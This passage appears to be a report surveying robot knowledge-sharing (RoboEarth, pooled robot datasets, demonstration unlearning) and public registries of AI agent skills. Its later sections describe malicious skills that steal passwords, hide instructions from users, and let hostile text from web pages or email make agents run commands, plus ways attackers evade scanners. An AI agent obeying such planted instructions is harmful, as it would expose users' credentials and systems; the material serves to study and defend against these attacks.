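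*Consumer Cloud Robotics and the Fair Information Practice Principles* (Proia, Simshaw and Hauser, 2013) examines household robots of this kind against principles that underlie much privacy regulation. The principle of focused collection says that an organisation should gather only the personal data it needs. RoboEarth would have had trouble following it, because no one can predict which objects in a mapped kitchen another robot will later look for, and the database was useful because it kept them all. The principle of access and accuracy gives people a way to see and correct data about themselves, but a resident who wanted to use it would have needed a removal procedure, which RoboEarth lacked.

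In *Robots in the Cloud with Privacy* (2013), the legal scholar Ugo Pagallo warns that household robots that share information through an online repository could collect data incessantly and in ways that are "out of control", because they act more and more autonomously. Pagallo also expects life with these robots to affect what counts as a reasonable expectation of privacy, a test that US courts use to decide when the constitution protects people against searches. For example, people could grow used to machines that map their kitchens, and courts could then conclude that they no longer expect privacy there.

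A later chapter, *Teaching “Consumer Robots” Respect for Informational Privacy* (Pagallo, 2015), discusses privacy by design, which means building legal safeguards into the technology itself. The simplest safeguard for a home map would be to remove the address before uploading it, but RoboEarth's robots used the address to find the right map. Object models are much easier to protect, since another robot can use the hinge position of a mass-produced cabinet without learning whose cabinet it came from.

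Liability for a bad download is a separate problem. Pagallo observes that lawyers compare responsibility for a robot to the traditional liability for harm by animals, children or employees, and wants them to pay more attention to how people train and manage their robots. Under all three comparisons, whoever is in charge of the robot would be liable. That makes sense if an owner has trained a robot badly, but less sense if the owner did nothing unusual and the robot downloaded a stranger's wrong measurement of a door.

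Suppose a robot follows such a measurement, pulls a cabinet door off its hinges and injures a patient. The patient might blame the hospital, the robot's manufacturer, the person who uploaded the measurement or the university that ran the server. The disclaimer in Perzylo's code rejects liability for any use of "this software", which may not cover data uploaded by somebody else, and the patient never agreed to it. The manufacturer and the hospital seem the more practical defendants because they chose to let a robot act on unchecked data near a patient, but a court could disagree.

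*Cloud Robotics Law and Regulation*, by Fosch Villaronga and Millard, helps explain why the answer is so uncertain. It finds that legal and ethical writing on robots largely ignores the data processing behind them, while writing on cloud computing rarely considers how people and machines interact. A harmful download involves both data processing and human-machine interaction. No lawsuit over RoboEarth seems to have tested any of these arguments.

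### After January 2014

The partners had no successor project ready when the EU funding ended. Gajan Mohanarajah, one of the Zurich researchers, told Cursor that there was no real plan for a "RoboEarth 2.0", though the partners might work together again on a smaller scale. René van de Molengraft, the project's leader, intended to continue in the same direction but did not yet know how or with whom.

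According to an undated notice on KnowRob's tutorial, the project has officially ended, the database will keep running "for a while", and nobody is maintaining the code. There seems to be no public record of when the server went offline or what happened to the entries. RoboEarth's documentation now labels the database package as available only for versions of ROS that are no longer supported.

In an interview for CORDIS's *A new World Wide Web strictly for robots*, Waibel complained that when a robot goes out of service, everything it has learned is lost. A shared database protects against the loss of any one robot, but someone must keep paying for its server. Independent copies would have reduced that dependence, though they make mistakes harder to withdraw.

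The only documented reasons for RoboEarth's end are that the grant ran out and nobody had arranged another. In accounts from the time, nobody blames safety, legal worries or a shortage of users, though a shortage of users is a plausible guess. Waibel wrote in Robohub in 2013 that an app store for robots would need many users and developers on a common platform, which seemed difficult to achieve. A shared database of recipes needed much the same thing. The funding model probably also worked against RoboEarth, because research grants pay for new demonstrations and a public database needs years of routine maintenance.

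Some of the software lasted longer. Rapyuta, the project's cloud computing service, let a robot with a cheap processor run heavy calculations on remote machines. Hunziker writes in *Rapyuta* that it gave users separate computing environments, which could exchange messages if required, and that the code was free under the Apache licence. Mohanarajah later co-founded Rapyuta Robotics. In an undated notice in the original code repository, the company promises a completely new open-source version called Rapyuta Core. Remote computing was probably easier to turn into a business than the database, because customers could run their own programs and did not have to trust a stranger's recipe.

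KnowRob, the reasoning software, existed before RoboEarth and remained in use after it ended. Michael Beetz's group in Bremen later used it in openEASE, a web service that lets researchers query detailed records of robot experiments. These records resemble the experiences that Tenorth and colleagues had hoped robots would upload, although openEASE serves researchers as well as robots. RoboEarth's vocabulary for recipes also appears in later work by Bozcuoğlu and Liu.

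## Pooled robot data and shared policies after RoboEarth

Later projects pooled recordings of movements and trained policies on them to give robots skills that a recipe could not. *LeRobot* (Cadene, Aliberts et al., 2026) describes this as a move from explicit models, which engineers write down, to implicit ones, which a system learns from data. A recipe for opening a cabinet has separate entries for the handle, the hinge and the steps. A learned policy, which has no such entries, takes camera images and an instruction such as "open the cabinet" and outputs the arm's next small movement several times a second.

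The best-known attempt to pool such recordings is *Open X-Embodiment* (O'Neill, Rehman and colleagues, 2023), which combined 60 existing datasets from 34 laboratories in a collaboration of 21 institutions. "Embodiment" is the field's word for a robot's body, including its sensors. The pool held more than a million recorded attempts at tasks by 22 kinds of robot, mostly picking things up and putting them down, with some rarer skills such as wiping and assembling. The aim was close to RoboEarth's. Google DeepMind announced the work in *Scaling up learning across many different robot types*, writing that the future of robotics depends on robots learning from each other.

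### Sixty datasets in one format

O'Neill and colleagues first converted every dataset to RLDS, a file format for sequences of observations and actions. RLDS allows for differences between robots, such as the number of cameras, so the same software could then read every file even though the contents were still not comparable.

For training, they chose one camera view from each dataset and resized the images to a common resolution. They reduced each action to seven numbers: three for the gripper's position, three for its rotation and one for how far it was open. They then rescaled each dataset's numbers to a common range and divided that range into 256 steps. They used an eighth number to signal when the robot should stop.

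An invented example shows what the rescaling does. Suppose the common range runs from −1 to 1, and each robot multiplies the policy's output u by its own largest recorded movement:

d = u × d_max.

If the policy outputs 0.5 for "forward", a small arm with a largest movement of 4 centimetres moves 2 centimetres, and a big arm with a largest movement of 10 centimetres moves 5, which is probably what everyone wants. But a third laboratory may have recorded speeds instead of distances, and a fourth may have measured "forward" from the gripper instead of the robot's base. If the fourth robot's gripper points down, a "forward" command drives it into the table.

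O'Neill and colleagues left these last two differences in place, and they acknowledge that the same action can produce very different motions on different robots. In RoboEarth's maze, engineers had agreed on what each move meant before any robot shared its table. O'Neill and colleagues' policy had to learn each laboratory's convention from the recordings. It could presumably tell the conventions apart because each robot and its surroundings look different on camera, but it has no such clue for a robot from outside the pool.

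### What the RT-X models gained

The team trained two existing designs, RT-1 and RT-2, on pooled recordings from nine kinds of robot arm, which were all the data they had at the time. RT-1 is a network with 35 million weights, built for robots. RT-2 has up to 55 billion weights and starts from a model already trained on images and text from the web. The team tested the new versions, called RT-1-X and RT-2-X, in 3,600 trials on six robots.

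Laboratories with little data of their own gained most. On five such datasets, the researchers compared RT-1-X with the model each dataset's creators had trained on it alone. RT-1-X did better on four of the five, and its mean success rate was 50% higher in relative terms. It also beat an RT-1 network trained on each laboratory's data alone by the same margin, so the improvement came from the other laboratories' recordings. The experiment doesn't show whether as many extra recordings from a laboratory's own robot would have helped more. They probably would have, but a small laboratory doesn't have that many.

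Where a laboratory already had a large dataset, the results were mixed:

| Robot and place of test | Creators' own model | RT-1, one dataset | RT-1-X, pooled | RT-2-X, pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WidowX, Stanford | 13% | 40% | 27% | 50% |
| WidowX, Berkeley | 13% | 30% | 27% | 30% |
| Google's robot | – | 92% | 73% | 91% |

The small network got worse at Google's tasks when it was also trained on everyone else's. O'Neill and colleagues call this underfitting, meaning the network was too small to absorb so much varied data. They write that the larger RT-2-X outperformed the single-dataset models, but it has a clear lead in only one of the three rows. Google's robot was one of the two largest sources of recordings, but its performance on its existing tasks did not improve.

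Google's robot did gain new skills from another robot's data. The researchers gave it tasks that appeared only in Bridge, a dataset recorded on the much smaller WidowX arm. RT-2, trained on the Google robot's own recordings, succeeded in 27.3% of trials, while RT-2-X, trained on the pooled data, succeeded in 75.8%. When the researchers removed Bridge from the pool and trained RT-2-X again, its success rate fell to 42.8%. This is much better evidence of one robot learning from another than RoboEarth's cabinet-door demonstration, because the researchers compared results with and without the other robot's data.

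Pooling can work between such different machines because much of a task doesn't depend on the arm. The WidowX recordings show what the objects look like, which instruction goes with which result, and roughly where a gripper should go. A model needs some general knowledge to use this information. A version of RT-2-X with 5 billion weights succeeded in 48.7% of these trials when it started from the web-trained model, and in none when it started from scratch.

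O'Neill and colleagues did not test any robot from outside the pool. They also offer no rule for predicting when data from one robot will help another, so their work has no equivalent of RoboEarth's capability matching.

### Open policies on unfamiliar robots

Several groups have since released open-weight policies, which anyone may download and run. Physical Intelligence released π0.5, which many researchers now use as a starting point. *SmolVLA* (2025) describes a much smaller policy trained on 481 datasets from volunteers. *Practice Makes Precise* (Docca, 2026) reports that NVIDIA introduced GR00T 2, the latest in its series of robot models, in November 2026.

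In *LAP*, Zha, Hancock and colleagues (2026) tested whether such policies work on a new arm without further training. They used three real arms that were not in the training data: a YAM, a Kinova and a Franka. The Franka is the make of arm used in DROID, a large public dataset, but this one had a different gripper and wrist camera. Each arm made 20 attempts at each of two tasks, such as putting a towel in a basket, and an attempt counted as a success only if the robot finished the whole task.

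All five released policies tested, including two versions of π0.5, scored zero on all three arms. One of the π0.5 versions had done well on the standard DROID robot, so a different gripper and camera were enough to make it fail on the same make of arm.

Zha and colleagues then trained their own policy, LAP-3B, largely on the Open X-Embodiment data, and it succeeded in more than half the trials. During training, software translated each recorded movement into a short sentence, such as "move forward 5 cm". The prompt stated whether "forward" was relative to the base or to the gripper, which removed the ambiguity that O'Neill and colleagues had left. A network with the same design and data but a more common way of encoding movements succeeded about half as often. The pooled recordings therefore contained knowledge that could transfer, and the usual training methods had failed to use much of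 it.

The tasks were fairly simple, and all three robots had a single arm. For harder tasks, such as hanging a roll of tape on a rack, LAP-3B still needed recordings from the new robot. Such extra training has risks. *pi05-so100-diverse*, the documentation for a policy derived from π0.5, cites a case in which π0.5 was trained on 250 recordings of one task, then stopped following instructions and replayed the movements it had memorised.

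Piseno, Tevet and Liu (2026), in *Cloak*, object that all the grippers in the LAP tests looked much alike. The gripper is in every frame from a wrist camera, so a policy can come to depend on its appearance and perform worse with an unfamiliar one, even if the movements are right. They use software to calculate which parts of the image the gripper covers, and mask those parts so that the policy ignores them. A policy trained this way on one gripper kept most of its performance on another gripper, another arm and a five-fingered hand, while an unmasked policy got much worse with the hand. But the tasks needed only two fingertips, which the hand could use like a gripper.

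Hiding a gripper cannot change what it is able to hold. *Cross-Embodiment Affordance Transfer for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) compares two grippers on the same arm that differ only in how wide they open. A network learned to mark the parts of an object that its gripper could grasp. The score was the overlap between the marked area and the correct area, divided by the total area covered by either:

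IoU = |marked ∩ correct| / |marked ∪ correct|.

In tests on the wide gripper, a network trained on that gripper's data scored 63.26% for grasps that wrap around an object, while one trained on the narrow gripper's data scored 26.63%. Transfer from the wide gripper to the narrow one worked well. A plausible reason for the low score is that the narrow gripper's data marks wide objects as impossible to hold, so the network could not learn from it how a wider gripper would hold them.

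Hands missing from the pooled data are harder still. *DexFormer 2.0* (2026) reports that a policy for many-fingered hands averaged 17.45% success on four new hands, even though it received a description of each. Shared policies can also leave a robot's sensors unused. According to a copy of the project's documentation on ecosyste.ms, the released RT-1-X model takes one ordinary camera image and no depth or wrist images.

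The best recent result came from giving the policy less to learn. *Supply Geometry, Learn Execution* (2026) tests a policy on five arms in simulation without further training. The policy averaged 80.2%, while earlier methods designed for transfer reached at most 33.0% and general-purpose policies scored near zero. It uses the positions of objects relative to the gripper and the constraints of the task, but no information about the arm's joints. Like RoboEarth's hinge model, it relies on geometry that any arm can use. The result still has to be confirmed on real robots, where a policy's estimates of object positions are likely to be worse.

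### Who accepts a dataset, and who finds the errors

A central team decided what to include in Open X-Embodiment, the 2023 pool. Its enrolment form accepts only datasets that are already public under a licence permitting commercial use, and contributors confirm that they have their institution's permission where they need it. They also supply details that let users select, for example, every recording from one make of robot arm. Users report technical faults publicly on GitHub, a site for sharing code, where ecosyste.ms counted 78 reports from 66 people.

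Most of the growth since then has been on the website of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Its LeRobot project provides free software, a common data format and support for cheap hardware, including an arm that costs about 225 euros. The number of robotics datasets on the site rose from 1,000 in early 2025 to 60,000 in mid-2026, according to Hugging Face's *The physical-AI data loop* (2026). Many of these datasets are tiny. Cadene and colleagues' totals imply an average of about 15 recordings per dataset for the cheap SO-100 arm and about 1,600 for the Franka Panda, which is common in research laboratories.

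Contributors publish these datasets themselves, so most of the checking is left to whoever later trains on them. Hugging Face's *LeRobot Community Datasets* (2025) reports that some task descriptions were blank and others consisted of "Hold" or "task desc". A camera called "laptop" showed the whole scene in one dataset and the view from the gripper in another. Some recordings lasted a single frame, and datasets for the same arm used different numbers of values to describe an action. RoboEarth's ontology was meant to prevent this sort of confusion, though it might not have worked with thousands of contributors.

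Hugging Face's *Lerobot Community Datasets v3* describes an attempt to clean up one such collection. The team started with 851 datasets and kept 791. They removed 15 to 20 for missing video files and 10 to 15 for incompatible data types, which explains at most 35 of the 60 removals. The 46 robot types in the collection include "so100" and "so100_follower", which appear to be two names for the same arm.

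These checks establish that a file will load, but they would not catch a volunteer who put the cup down in the wrong place every time. *MolmoAct2* (2026) describes a stricter procedure for 1,222 datasets from 377 users. After checking the files and licences, the developers used software to score how well the robot performed its task, and kept a dataset only if its average score over three recordings passed a threshold. They set the threshold using datasets that people had inspected. Because only three recordings were scored, a dataset with faults in the others could still pass. SmolVLA's developers addressed faults in the task descriptions by having a vision-language model write new ones, which is quick but can introduce new mistakes.

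Licences are clearer than they were in RoboEarth. The 2023 project released its software under Apache 2.0 and everything else under CC-BY, without a warranty. CC-BY lets anyone use, alter and sell the material if they credit the source. On Hugging Face, contributors choose the licence, and the survey *Physical AI* (2026) notes that some datasets restrict access. As in RoboEarth, users don't have to contribute anything in return.

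### Taking a recording back

A contributor to LeRobot can delete a dataset from their own page, which delists it. This doesn't affect the cleaned collection of 791, which stores its own copies in folders named after the contributors. It also doesn't affect pi05-so100-diverse, whose developer trained it on that collection, starting from the π0.5 weights. The contributor can't revoke the licence either, because Apache 2.0 and CC-BY are both irrevocable for people who comply with them. Neither the 2023 pool nor LeRobot seems to have a procedure for notifying everyone who has trained on a withdrawn dataset.

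A recall would also have to correct the policies trained on the recalled data. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Demonstration Unlearning in Imitation Learning for Robotics*, tested whether this is possible without retraining from scratch. They recorded 130 demonstrations of a robot arm moving a cup, including 30 that taught it to let go in the wrong place and topple the cup. A policy trained on all 130 succeeded in 5 of 20 trials, and one trained only on the 100 good demonstrations succeeded in all 20.

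Li and colleagues then tried to repair the first policy. The best method adjusted the policy's weights so that it followed the good demonstrations at the point where they diverged from the bad ones. This raised its success rate to 18 of 20, and someone watching the robot might have concluded that the 30 recordings no longer influenced it.

An audit showed otherwise by measuring how closely the policy fitted each recording, since a policy usually fits recordings it trained on better than those it didn't. A score of 1 means the audit could always distinguish a withdrawn recording from an unused one, and 0.5 means it did no better than chance. The repaired policy scored 1.000, the same as before the repair, while the policy trained without the bad recordings scored 0.639. The repair had changed the moment of letting go, but the policy still fitted the rest of each withdrawn recording.

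None of the repaired policies matched retraining on both behaviour and traces of the data. The team found the same pattern when they adapted π0.5 to the task. Repair raised its success from 2 of 20 to 17 of 20, but the audit score stayed at 1.000. These are small tests on one task, and the researchers knew exactly which recordings to remove. The repair may satisfy someone who complains that the robot topples cups, but it should not satisfy someone who wants a video of their kitchen removed from the policy.

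Repairing behaviour can also be difficult. *VLA-Forget* (2026), which proposes a method for removing unwanted behaviour from robot policies, explains that a fault can be in the part that processes images, the part that links images to words or the part that chooses actions. Editing one part may leave the fault in another. The reliable remedy is to train again without the withdrawn data, which is practical for 130 recordings of a cup but may not be for a million recordings from 34 laboratories. Developers of general-purpose models face the same problem on a larger scale.

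### What a policy lacks that a recipe had

A robot running a shared policy can do something none of its engineers programmed, such as unscrewing a cap, if the pool contains enough recordings of that task.

Users can check less of a shared policy before running it than they could of a RoboEarth recipe. A careful reader could have found the missing check in RoboEarth's drink recipe, but a policy has no readable steps, so the user has to try it, and trials can miss a fault. When Li and colleagues tested π0.5 after training it on the bad demonstrations, it toppled or misplaced the cup from 18 of 20 starting positions and worked from the other two, so a user who tested only those two would have approved it.

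Policies also come without a list of requirements. The LeRobot format records the type of robot, its sensors and the frame rate, but these describe the robot that made the recordings, and another robot may or may not need to match them. A proper list would be hard to write. Engineers would remember to require a gripper and a camera, but few would have thought to specify how the gripper had to look from a wrist camera before the tests by Zha and Piseno and their colleagues.

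Some developers are now bringing readable steps back. *FineART* (Choghari, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) released 40,543 recordings with a label for each step. An ordinary dataset would label a task "unpack the box", while these labels list opening the box with a cutter, unfolding the flaps and removing the items. The paper also released a policy that works through such steps, which should make it easier to see where a task went wrong, although a network still controls the movements within each step. Docca describes another approach, in which general-purpose AI agents write readable code for robots. An engineer can check this code for a missing step before the robot moves, as one could with a recipe.

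## Public registries of skills for AI agents

People who use AI agents for programming and office work already share readable instructions on a very large scale. An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it open files, run programs and use websites. An agent skill is a package of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent loads when a task needs it. Skills are the closest current counterpart to RoboEarth's action recipes, since both describe a procedure and rely on the machine that follows it to have the basic abilities.

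Anthropic introduced the skill format in October 2025 for its programming agent, Claude Code. By early 2026, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI also supported it, according to *Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026). *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) counted about 37,000 public skills in January 2026 and just over two million a few months later, though the later count includes some duplicates.

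### From a folder to a finished task

A skill is a folder in which Agent Skills' *Specification* requires only one file, SKILL.md. This file begins with a name of up to 64 characters and a description of up to 1,024, followed by instructions in ordinary prose, in any form the author likes. The folder may also contain scripts, reference documents and materials such as templates.

Anthropic's documentation includes an example skill for reviewing code. The author creates a folder called "quality-review" and writes the description, "Review code for bugs, security, and performance". The instructions tell the agent to check the selected code or the latest changes for likely bugs, unusual cases and security problems. The author then puts the skill in a plugin, Claude Code's package for add-ons, lists the plugin in a catalogue and uploads everything to a site such as GitHub, all without anyone else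 having to look at the skill.

A user first adds the catalogue to Claude Code. This step installs nothing, and the user then chooses the plugin to install. If the author later improves the instructions, users can update their copies with one command.

When an agent starts, it loads only the name and description of each installed skill, about 100 tokens per skill (a token is a word or part of a word). It loads a skill's full instructions, ideally under 5,000 tokens, when it decides to use the skill, and opens the other files only if it needs them. An agent with 50 skills therefore starts with about 5,000 tokens of descriptions instead of up to 250,000 tokens of instructions. Loading on demand avoids a problem similar to one in RoboEarth, where robots recognised fewer objects when they carried too many models.

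The code-review example contains a setting that stops the model from starting the skill by itself, so the user has to call it by name. Without that setting, a user could write "check my changes before I send them", and the model would have to match that request to the quality-review skill.

### A description in place of a capability check

| | RoboEarth recipe | Agent skill |
|---|---|---|
| Steps | Terms from a shared ontology | Ordinary prose |
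| Search | By label, or by class of action and object | By name and description |
| Requirements | A list, plus those inherited from the ontology | Optional note of up to 500 characters |
| Program code | Left mostly to the robot | Optional scripts |
| Record of success | Fields for attempts and successes | No standard field |
| Licence | None known for the database's contents | Optional field |

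The model reads a skill's description and judges whether it suits the task, with no formal counterpart to RoboEarth's capability matching. Publishing is much easier because authors don't have to learn an ontology, and users don't have to describe their computers in one. Small gaps are also less serious, since an agent without one program can often use another, whereas a robot without a listed component failed RoboEarth's check.

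A skill in this format may not produce the intended result. An optional note can specify which version of Python the skill needs, but according to the format's documentation, most skills don't need such a note. The official validation tool checks only the fields and the naming rules, so it would accept a skill whose instructions were wrong.

A skill's description can also suit a task when the skill itself does not. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility*, had a language model rank public skills by their relevance to various tasks. For the task of cleaning up laboratory results recorded in mixed units, the model ranked a medical unit converter first. But the user had to tell the converter which units the numbers were in, and working that out was part of the task. The second choice, a skill for cleaning clinical data, covered more of the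 work.

Cheng and colleagues then had a model split each task into basic operations and compare them with what each skill provided. The score was

match = (F + 0.5P − C) / N,

where N is the number of operations in the task, F the number that the skill fully supports, P the number it partly supports, and C the number for which its procedure breaks the task's rules. A skill that fully supports one operation out of four and offers nothing for the rest scores 0.25. This brings back something like capability matching, with a model's judgement in place of an ontology.

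Choosing skills by this score raised the pass rate by 4.35 percentage points in two set-ups and 5.80 in a third. Each set-up had only 69 runs per choice of skill, so the improvement was three or four extra successes, which is encouraging but could easily be luck.

### Whether skills help

Li, Liu and colleagues measured the effect of skills by running the same 87 tasks with and without them and changing nothing else. The tasks covered eight fields, including natural science, finance and cybersecurity. The skills came from public collections or from contributors' own experience, and reviewers rejected any that gave away the answer to a task. Software marked each result as a pass or a fail. The team tested 18 combinations of a model and a harness, the program that gives the model its tools and carries out its commands. The average pass rate rose from 33.9% without skills to 50.5% with them.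 Every combination improved, by between 4.1 and 25.7 percentage points.

Skills added 28.8 points on natural science tasks but only 11.6 on software engineering tasks, probably because models already contain more knowledge about programming. Skills of moderate length added about 21 points, while exhaustive ones added less than one. The overall average probably overstates what a typical skill adds, because the developers rejected tasks on which skills made no measurable difference.

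*SWE-Skills-Bench* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 98 public skills for software engineering. A model wrote ten assignments for each skill, based on what the skill was supposed to do. Agents attempted every assignment with and without the skill in four set-ups, which gave 3,920 pairs of runs. On average, they passed 76.6% of the checks without the skill and 76.9% with it.

The most helpful skill, for a library that manages a program's settings, added 17.7 points. In half of the runs without it, the agents never used the expected library. The most harmful skill subtracted 17.0 points, because agents copied its templates even where these contradicted the assignment's instructions.

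Han and colleagues found a statistically significant effect for only six of the 98 skills, four helpful and two harmful. Some of these may be false positives, since a test at the usual 5% threshold would flag about five skills even if none had any effect. The result for the settings library skill is still convincing because the skill helped in all four set-ups. With only ten assignments per skill, the test could also have missed modest effects.

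Another experiment by Cheng and colleagues helps explain why the two benchmarks differ so much. On 23 of the SkillsBench tasks, they replaced the supplied skill with the one a model ranked most relevant among 37,596 popular public skills. GPT-5.5 passed 36.2% of its runs without a skill, 42.0% with the downloaded skill and 49.3% with the benchmark's own. A smaller model, Qwen3.5-27B, fell from 17.4% without a skill to 14.5% with the downloaded one, although the difference was only two runs. An ordinary public skill probably helps less than a carefully selected one, and sometimes doesn't help at all.

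The same skill can also help one agent and hinder another. In an exam-scheduling task, the skills recommended an exact but demanding mathematical method. A DeepSeek model passed all three runs without the skills and ran out of time in all three with them. GPT-5.5 passed all three with the same skills and harness, in one case by switching to a simpler method when the recommended one stalled. RoboEarth's capability check would have missed this problem too, because the DeepSeek model had the tools it needed but used them badly.

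Li, Liu and colleagues had agents in three set-ups write their own skills before each task, and pass rates were 8.1 to 11.5 percentage points lower than with no skills. In some runs the agent never opened the skills it had written. In others, writing the skills interfered with the task, or the agent confidently wrote skills that were wrong.

Newer results are better for automatically improved skills. *Skill∞* (2026) presents a method for optimising a generic skill for the task. GPT-6 Luna, a recent OpenAI model, passed 60.7% of SkillsBench runs with these optimised skills, 56.4% with skills that people had selected, 45.5% with no skills, and 42.9% with skills it had simply written for itself. The problem therefore seems to be using a model's first attempt, and a registry could reasonably accept skills written by models if someone had tested them.

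### What happened when anyone could publish

ClawHub is the public registry for OpenClaw, an AI assistant that people run on their own computers. In February 2026, The Hacker News (2026) reported that the company Koi Security had checked 2,857 ClawHub skills and found 341 malicious ones, 335 of them from a single campaign. The campaign's skills looked useful but told users to first install another program, which was designed to steal passwords and other data. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover Over 200 Malicious Skills on OpenClaw Distributing Password-Stealing Malware* (2026) describes more than 230 harmful skills that researchers found within six days, many posing as tools for trading cryptocurrency or managing social media. The two counts probably overlap.

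A harmful RoboEarth recipe could only have combined abilities that the robot already had. A skill can include its own programs, which run with all the user's permissions, and 44% of ClawHub's skills contain code. The written instructions alone can also do damage, since the agent is likely to follow them.

Larger scans found much lower rates. Liu, Chen and colleagues collected 98,380 skills from two other registries in January 2026 and searched them for 14 suspicious patterns, such as code that reads passwords or instructions hidden from the user. The search flagged 4,287 skills. They ran each one in a sealed environment stocked with fake passwords and recorded what it did. They then reviewed the 762 that behaved suspiciously and confirmed 157 as malicious. One attacker had published more than half of these.

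In *ClawHub Security Signals*, Koc, Rivera and colleagues (2026) released the ClawHub registry's own verdicts on its skills as of 31 May. ClawHub uses three scanners, and a language model weighs their reports. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) describes a scan of three marketplaces in which software picks out suspicious passages for a model to judge.

| Scan | Skills | Malicious |
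|---|---|---|
| Koi Security | 2,857 | 341 (11.9%) |
| Liu, Chen and colleagues | 98,380 | 157 (0.16%) |
| ClawHub's own verdicts | 67,453 | 206 (0.31%) |
| *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills* | 134,934 | 82 with a hidden purpose (0.06%) |

The percentages are hard to compare. Koi's audit took place around the time of a large campaign, and ClawHub's verdicts date from after moderators had dealt with it. Liu, Chen and colleagues did not run the 94,093 skills that matched no pattern, so they may have missed some malicious ones. Scans also miss skills that have already disappeared. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) reports that 17.3% of the skills in its initial crawl came from repositories that no longer existed, and malicious skills are probably more likely than others to disappear.

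### Why most alarms are false

Marketplaces' own scanners flag many skills that look harmless in context. *Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) reports that scanners flagged 46.8% of skills on ClawHub, 23% on Skills.sh and 6% on SkillsDirectory. In 2,887 cases where scanners had flagged a skill from a GitHub project, Holzbauer and colleagues compared the skill with the rest of the project. Only 15 (0.52%) still looked suspicious. For example, a skill that uploads files may look alarming by itself but makes sense in a project for backing up files. However, an attacker can get past this check by copying a respectable project and adding a harmful skill to it.

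*Scientific Agent Skills* (2026), by the maintainers of one library, describes a common mistake made by scanners. Many skills need an access key to use an online service, and some scanner rules mistake a skill that reads its own key and contacts its own service for one that steals the key. The maintainers ask users to check each warning against the skill before acting on it. This is sensible advice, but users who can follow it have little need for the scanner. Users can't safely dismiss every warning, since the maintainers also found and fixed a real fault that a similar rule had detected.

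ClawHub's three scanners rarely flagged the same skills. Koc and colleagues report that 81.9% of the flagged skills were flagged by only one scanner. They argue that this is not a defect, because the scanners look for different things. VirusTotal mainly looks for known malicious files, while NVIDIA's SkillSpector looks for risky instructions and excessive permissions. This explanation is plausible, although several of the researchers work for OpenClaw or NVIDIA, but it doesn't help users much. ClawHub's final verdict was "suspicious" for 25,504 skills, more than a third of the registry, and people who see a warning that often will probably learn to ignore it.

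Honest authors also make mistakes that attackers can exploit. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills*, screened all 48,682 skills on ClawHub in March 2026 and reviewed 3,428 alerts by hand. They confirmed 315 skills in which text passed on by the agent could run as a command. The agent may take that text from a web page or an email written by an attacker.

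They then gave a live agent 200 of the flagged skills, together with hostile text that contained a harmless test command. The command ran in 48.5% of cases, but it ran through a fault in the skill in only 5.0%. In almost all the other cases where it ran, the agent's own command line ran it before the skill started. Fixing every faulty skill would therefore leave most of this danger in place until developers also changed how agents pass text to their tools.

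### Scanning, signing and review

ClawHub responded to the first malicious skills by working with VirusTotal to screen what people publish. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reports that the skills from those campaigns are now gone from the marketplace or marked as malicious. By May 2026 new skills had to be scanned and automatically evaluated before they appeared in the catalogue. Users can also report a skill and moderators can hide it, a form of human moderation that RoboEarth's researchers had only raised as a possibility. But OpenClaw's *Moderation and Account Safety* tells users to report ordinary security flaws to the skill's publisher, because ClawHub does not fix other people's code.

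Signing has made less progress. A digital signature lets a user confirm who published a skill and that nobody has altered it since. Koc and colleagues describe it as a proposal that ClawHub had not yet implemented. *Agent Skills discovery*, from specification.website, describes a related draft standard, under which a website lists its skills with a short code computed from each file. If someone alters the file, the code no longer matches. Neither method would stop a publisher from signing or listing a harmful skill.

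A check at publication also misses later changes. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever*, from August 2026, describes attackers who copied popular skills and later added harmful code to the copies. Being able to update a skill for all its users helps an author correct mistakes, but here it let attackers bypass the initial check.

Scanner coverage was still patchy in late 2026. *Skill or Threat?* (2026) identifies 1,082 skills that seemed to be on both ClawHub and Skills.sh, but only 386 of them had traceable public reports from all four scanners studied. Novaknown's *Anthropic Sold Small Teams Claude Add-ons and Kept the Malware Check* (2026) reports that Anthropic began scanning add-ons for malicious code in August, but only for customers on its Enterprise plan, which requires at least 20 seats. Smaller companies have to read the code themselves,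 although they are probably less likely to employ someone who can.

Malicious skills can pass audits. ThreatRoundup's *Fake ‘Improved’ Claude Skills Are Planting a Windows Trojan* (2026) describes one that was still on Skills.sh in late November with passes from three separate audits.

### What happens to installed copies

OpenClaw's rules call some withdrawn ClawHub listings "revoked", but this means only that people can no longer install the skill. The rules contain no procedure for notifying existing users or removing the skill from their machines.

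Claude Code may go further. An unofficial copy of its source code on Tangled includes a function that, if the catalogue's owner has switched it on, compares the installed plugins with the catalogue and uninstalls any that the owner has removed. The current version may work differently. This comes close to a recall for the copies that Claude Code manages, but it would not reach copies saved elsewhere or built into other skills.

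A malicious skill can stay online after a registry removes it. The registries removed all 157 malicious skills that Liu, Chen and colleagues reported, but they mainly list folders that developers keep on GitHub, and removing a listing doesn't delete the folder. In the November case, the attacker's original account was gone, but ThreatRoundup reports that 487 public repositories still contained the harmful files. Most were copies of other repositories. Another 20 belonged to real developers, and the attacker had used a stolen access key to add the files to them.

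A marketplace can also keep listing a skill after its author no longer controls it. Holzbauer and colleagues found seven abandoned GitHub repositories that an attacker could have taken over, and marketplaces still listed 121 skills from them. Anyone who installed one of these skills after a takeover would have received whatever the attacker had put in the repository. One of the skills had more than 1,000 recorded installations.

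Even a complete recall could not undo what a skill had already done. If the skill has sent a user's passwords to an attacker, the user has to change them, and will only know to do so if someone explains why the skill was removed.

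## Passing on model weights and model outputs

An agent skill adds instructions to an already trained model. AI developers can also pass on the trained behaviour itself in two ways. A developer can release a model's weights so that anyone can run an exact copy, or a second developer can train another model on the first model's answers, which is called distillation. The model's owner has to decide to release the weights, but distillation requires only access to the model, and the owner may not know about it.

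### Copying weights and copying answers

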